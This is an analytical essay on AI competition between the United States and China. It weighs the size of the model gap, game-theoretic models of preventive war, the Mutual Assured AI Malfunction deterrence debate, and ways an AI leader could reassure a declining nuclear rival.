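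*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and late May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag depends a good deal on how one measures it. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a narrower gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford's annual AI Index. It also reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, so American companies have not turned their spending into a long lead, though they might have better models that they haven't released.

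By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a seven-month lead would be worth 30 years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress ran about 50 times faster than it did then. The United States would also have to keep its full seven-month lead as progress sped up.

Epoch AI finds that the best score among AI models has climbed in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the pace was about 13 points a year. If AI were already making AI research much faster, the pace should be increasing. Progress did speed up from the 6 points a year of models without step-by-step reasoning, but that change coincided with the invention of reasoning models.

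This is only indirect evidence. The line could stay straight even if research were getting faster, if each extra point is harder to gain than the last. Companies have also spent far more on chips every year, which should have bent the line upwards by itself. AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

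The lag between the two countries also supports this. In Sytsma's model, a technology gap that compounded at his maximum rate would have more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, but the American lead did not. This could change if AI systems did most of the research, which is the situation he was modelling.

### A larger economy and the power to compel

Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage would not by itself let the leader coerce other states. That would depend on nuclear deterrence, institutions and governments' choices. North Korea's case suggests that even an extreme gap may achieve little. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The gap per person is roughly 75-fold, not far short of Sytsma's 100-fold mark, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

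Lonergan and Jensen argue in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* that the United States should worry about a rival's lead only if it is large enough to undermine American security. They don't think Chinese dominance in AI would be an existential threat, partly because the United States has a nuclear deterrent. The same reasoning applies to China and Russia, provided their leaders see falling behind as tolerable.

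To turn wealth into power over a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would need the rival to depend on it. A leader whose AI designed the best medicines, materials and machines could threaten to stop selling them, and the threat would grow stronger as its products improved. But Davidson's route to outgrowing the world requires the leader to limit trade and withhold technology so that others can't copy it, which would reduce the leader's leverage from trade.

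Growth doesn't help much in a contest of nuclear risk either, and it could make the leader more cautious. In the earlier brinkmanship example, the leader would accept at most about a 2% risk of nuclear war. If growth doubled what it would lose in that war without raising the value of what it wanted, the limit would fall to about 1%.

A much larger economy can clearly pay a rival for concessions. If the leader's economy is 15 times the size of its rival's, 1% of the leader's annual output equals 15% of the rival's. West Germany's loans and payments, which were far smaller than that, helped win Soviet consent to German unity inside NATO in 1990. Because a government can accept money without backing down to a threat, payment might obtain trade concessions, limits on arms sales or even restrictions on AI research that the leader could not safely demand. It is hard to imagine a nuclear state selling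 its deterrent or its leaders' hold on power at any price.

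## When a rival would treat gradual decline as a vital threat

A rival could tolerate the loss of each market, ally or research lead and still conclude that the losses together would leave it at the AI leader's mercy. It would then have a reason to act while it was still strong enough. The temptation would depend partly on how it expected the leader to use its growing power, and the leader can't easily make a believable promise to hold back.

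### Why a declining state might fight early

War destroys wealth and lives, so there is usually some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational governments may still fail to reach such a deal because nobody can enforce it. He imagined two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate.

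A rising state faces a similar commitment problem, because it can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this leads to war. Suppose two states divide something that yields 100 a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance from next year on, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of the yield. Fighting now would give the declining state 54 a year on average (60% of 90). If it waits, the rising state could expect 63 a year from a war (70% of 90) and would accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 37 a year.

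The rising state could hand over all 100 this year as compensation. But if the declining state's government values each year's income 5% less than the previous year's, the 54 a year forever that it expects from fighting is worth 1,080 today, while 100 now and 37 a year afterwards is worth only 803. It should therefore fight. Both states would do better if the declining one received 54 a year without a war, but both know that next year the rising state would be strong enough to cut the payment to 37.

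The size and speed of the decline make a large difference.

| How the declining state's chance of winning changes | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 30% next year | 1,080 | 803 |
| Falls from 60% to 55% next year | 1,080 | 1,230 |
| Falls from 60% to 30%, one point a year | 1,080 | 1,280 |

In the slow case, the rising state can make generous concessions in the early years, and the worst years are too far off to matter much. The declining state also has to believe that the change is coming. A mistaken belief would be enough, as with the fear of a disarming strike.

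Nuclear weapons make deliberate war a much worse option. In Powell's model, even a very patient government fights only if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the disputed benefits that would survive a war, exceeds the share a war would destroy. If war would destroy more than half of the benefits, no fall in its chance of winning is large enough to make it fight. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore be more likely to choose sabotage, or a crisis with a small risk of nuclear war, than an all-out attack.

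### What declining powers have done

Britain let the United States overtake it without going to war. In 1896 it agreed, under American pressure, to arbitrate the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a say over any canal across Central America. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's. The shift took decades, and Britain had a more threatening rival in Germany.

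Japan faced a much faster change in 1941. In July Washington froze its assets, which cut off roughly four-fifths of its oil. Japanese naval planners expected their stocks to last about two years, while the American fleet was growing quickly. Japan attacked in December, although many of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Japan as a weak but rising state, the kind that Fearon's and Powell's models predict will keep the peace. The embargo may explain why Japan attacked anyway, since it made the country expect to get weaker. An AI leader that suddenly closed a chokepoint could give a rival the same expectation.

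The United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union after 1945, when it knew that its nuclear monopoly would end. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. But the United States also held back after the first Soviet test in 1949, when it still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. In 1950 the Truman administration disowned a speech by its navy secretary, Francis Matthews, who said the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. By early 1955 Eisenhower's official policy ruled out preventive war, and in 1964 Lyndon Johnson decided not to attack China's nuclear sites before its first test.

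American leaders thus accepted the loss of a very large advantage. But they didn't expect the loss to end their system of government, so their restraint is weaker evidence of how a rival that feared such an outcome would act.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to be less patient about AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from secretly corrupting training runs to bombing datacentres. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM rivals attack first to prevent the danger from arising.

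*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* derives the motive for such attacks from Fearon's argument. Once a state has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can punish it for breaking earlier promises, so rivals have a reason to stop it beforehand, even if they would gladly accept a share of the wealth it offers them. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a rival might expect a limited attack, such as a cyber or conventional one, not to escalate.

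Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates a critique he wrote with RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman. They think the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They see no obvious threshold for attacking, and they doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. Each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. They also argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

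Outsiders can see only part of a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can track datacentres and chips but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Washington might overlook a real breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

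Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. The red line they propose is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors fully autonomously. They expect most paths from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. They also think a vague line can deter. No state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never specified how much damage would bring nuclear retaliation. A rival could start with minor sabotage to show where its line was, and the leader would have to spend money and time protecting its datacentres even if it continued its AI project.

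The power-grid comparison is weak because a blackout is a public event and the United States would retaliate afterwards, whereas a state practising MAIM has to act on secret intelligence before any harm occurs. Starting with minor sabotage is a better answer. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage works even if nobody can trace it. That is true if the aim is delay, but a saboteur that wanted to mark a red line would have to give up deniability.

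IAPS estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. It gets that figure by multiplying three guesses: a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that Washington will back down.

MAIM fits a sudden bid for dominance better than a gradual decline. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no state would gain complete dominance in a single moment. If he is right, rivals have less reason to panic. But they also have no obvious moment to resist, which IAPS notes the United States could exploit by adding computing power slowly.

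### Losing ground without a moment to resist

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how an AI leader could gradually weaken a nuclear state. It could build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan and use propaganda to convince China's elite that a war there would be unwinnable. It could also slow the rival's industry and military research with deniable attacks, and use its growing lead to demand more. Attacks that cut a rival's growth from 3% to 2% a year would leave its economy about 18% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and its economists might struggle to tell sabotage from bad policy.

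According to the essay, nobody can easily predict which demand would cross the rival's nuclear threshold, so the leader's AI would have to predict or manipulate the decisions of a few people under great stress. The rival's own AI advisers could expose much of the manipulation.

The strategy works only if the rival misjudges its total loss, or if it foresees the total and still prefers each loss to war. Powell restates a 1996 result of Fearon's showing that the second is possible. In Fearon's model, one state demands territory a little at a time, and each gain strengthens it for the next demand. The other state foresees this and still never fights, because each demand leaves it no worse off than a war would. War comes only if a concession makes the balance of power jump, as surrendering a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, the jump must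 be at least 11 points. An AI leader following this strategy would have to avoid any demand that would suddenly weaken its rival, such as one to give up its early-warning radars.

Uncertainty about the leader's aims could make the rival even less likely to resist. Suppose the rival would lose 30 units of value through gradual decline and 100 in a nuclear disaster. Suppose also that resisting can prevent further losses but cannot recover earlier ones. The rival becomes surer of the leader's intentions as its losses mount, but by then it has less left to save by resisting.

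| Already lost | Still to lose | Rival's estimate that the leader will take the rest | Highest risk of disaster worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 9% |

The rival never has reason to run more than a 10% risk, although a 30% risk would have been worth running to prevent a certain loss of 30. The percentages are invented, but the difficulty is real, because the rival's evidence of the coming loss is weakest while it could still prevent most of it.

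Later losses would probably hurt more than earlier ones, however, because they would come closer to threatening the rival's survival. The rival can also suddenly recognize a pattern in its losses. Britain accepted Germany's annexation of Austria and the Czech borderlands in 1938. According to Powell, after Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, Britain became increasingly sure that it could not satisfy him. It went to war over Poland six months later, mainly because of what it expected him to demand next.

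*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rates the chances of disempowering China as low because China has its own AI industry, which it could use to resist persuasion and improve its deterrent. The essay predicts that Russia, which can barely compete in AI, will lose most of its non-nuclear influence and that smaller nuclear states will risk becoming vassals. "Vassals" seems too strong, since North Korea has kept its weapons despite depending on China.

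### What a leader could offer

An AI leader could try to make decline acceptable to a rival by showing that it would not exploit that decline. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and define it narrowly, as a commitment not to threaten other countries' survival. They see two main obstacles. A promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds.

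Libya illustrates the second obstacle. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

Public promises would be easy to make. Congress could tighten its control over military action, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. But in Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Spending money just to show good faith would not prove it, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

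They therefore consider escrow, in which the leader would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its word. Money would become a weaker guarantee as the leader grew richer. After ten years of 30% annual growth, a deposit that began at 3% of the leader's annual output would equal only about 0.2% of it. AI chips might work better. They could be kept in a country the leader did not control, where the leader could still use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. No government has tried anything like this, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to it today.

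Sharing the gains from AI raises Powell's problem again, since the leader could stop paying once it was strong enough. Factories, chips and copies of AI models on the rival's own territory would be more convincing than promised payments because the leader could not easily take them back. For the same reason, the leader would give up part of its lead by providing them.

Limits on AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to confirm that the leader's known systems lacked dangerous abilities and that it had no secret systems. Ordinary research could still produce new weapons. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked, but each side would have a reason to look for ways to fool these weapons.

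A rival with a secure second-strike capability doesn't have to rely on these promises for its survival, so the leader's most useful offer may be to protect that capability by limiting its own missile defences and submarine tracking. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. A rival would probably want enough spare missiles and submarines to keep its second-strike capability secure if a similar agreement ended.

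Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible if the rival is unsure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage or would abuse it, because reassurance then only has to keep the rival's fear below the point at which it would attack. If the rival declines gradually, the leader has years to build a record of restraint. But using each new advantage to extract another concession would spoil that record, so the leader may have to choose between winning lesser demands and convincing its rival that it won't make greater ones.
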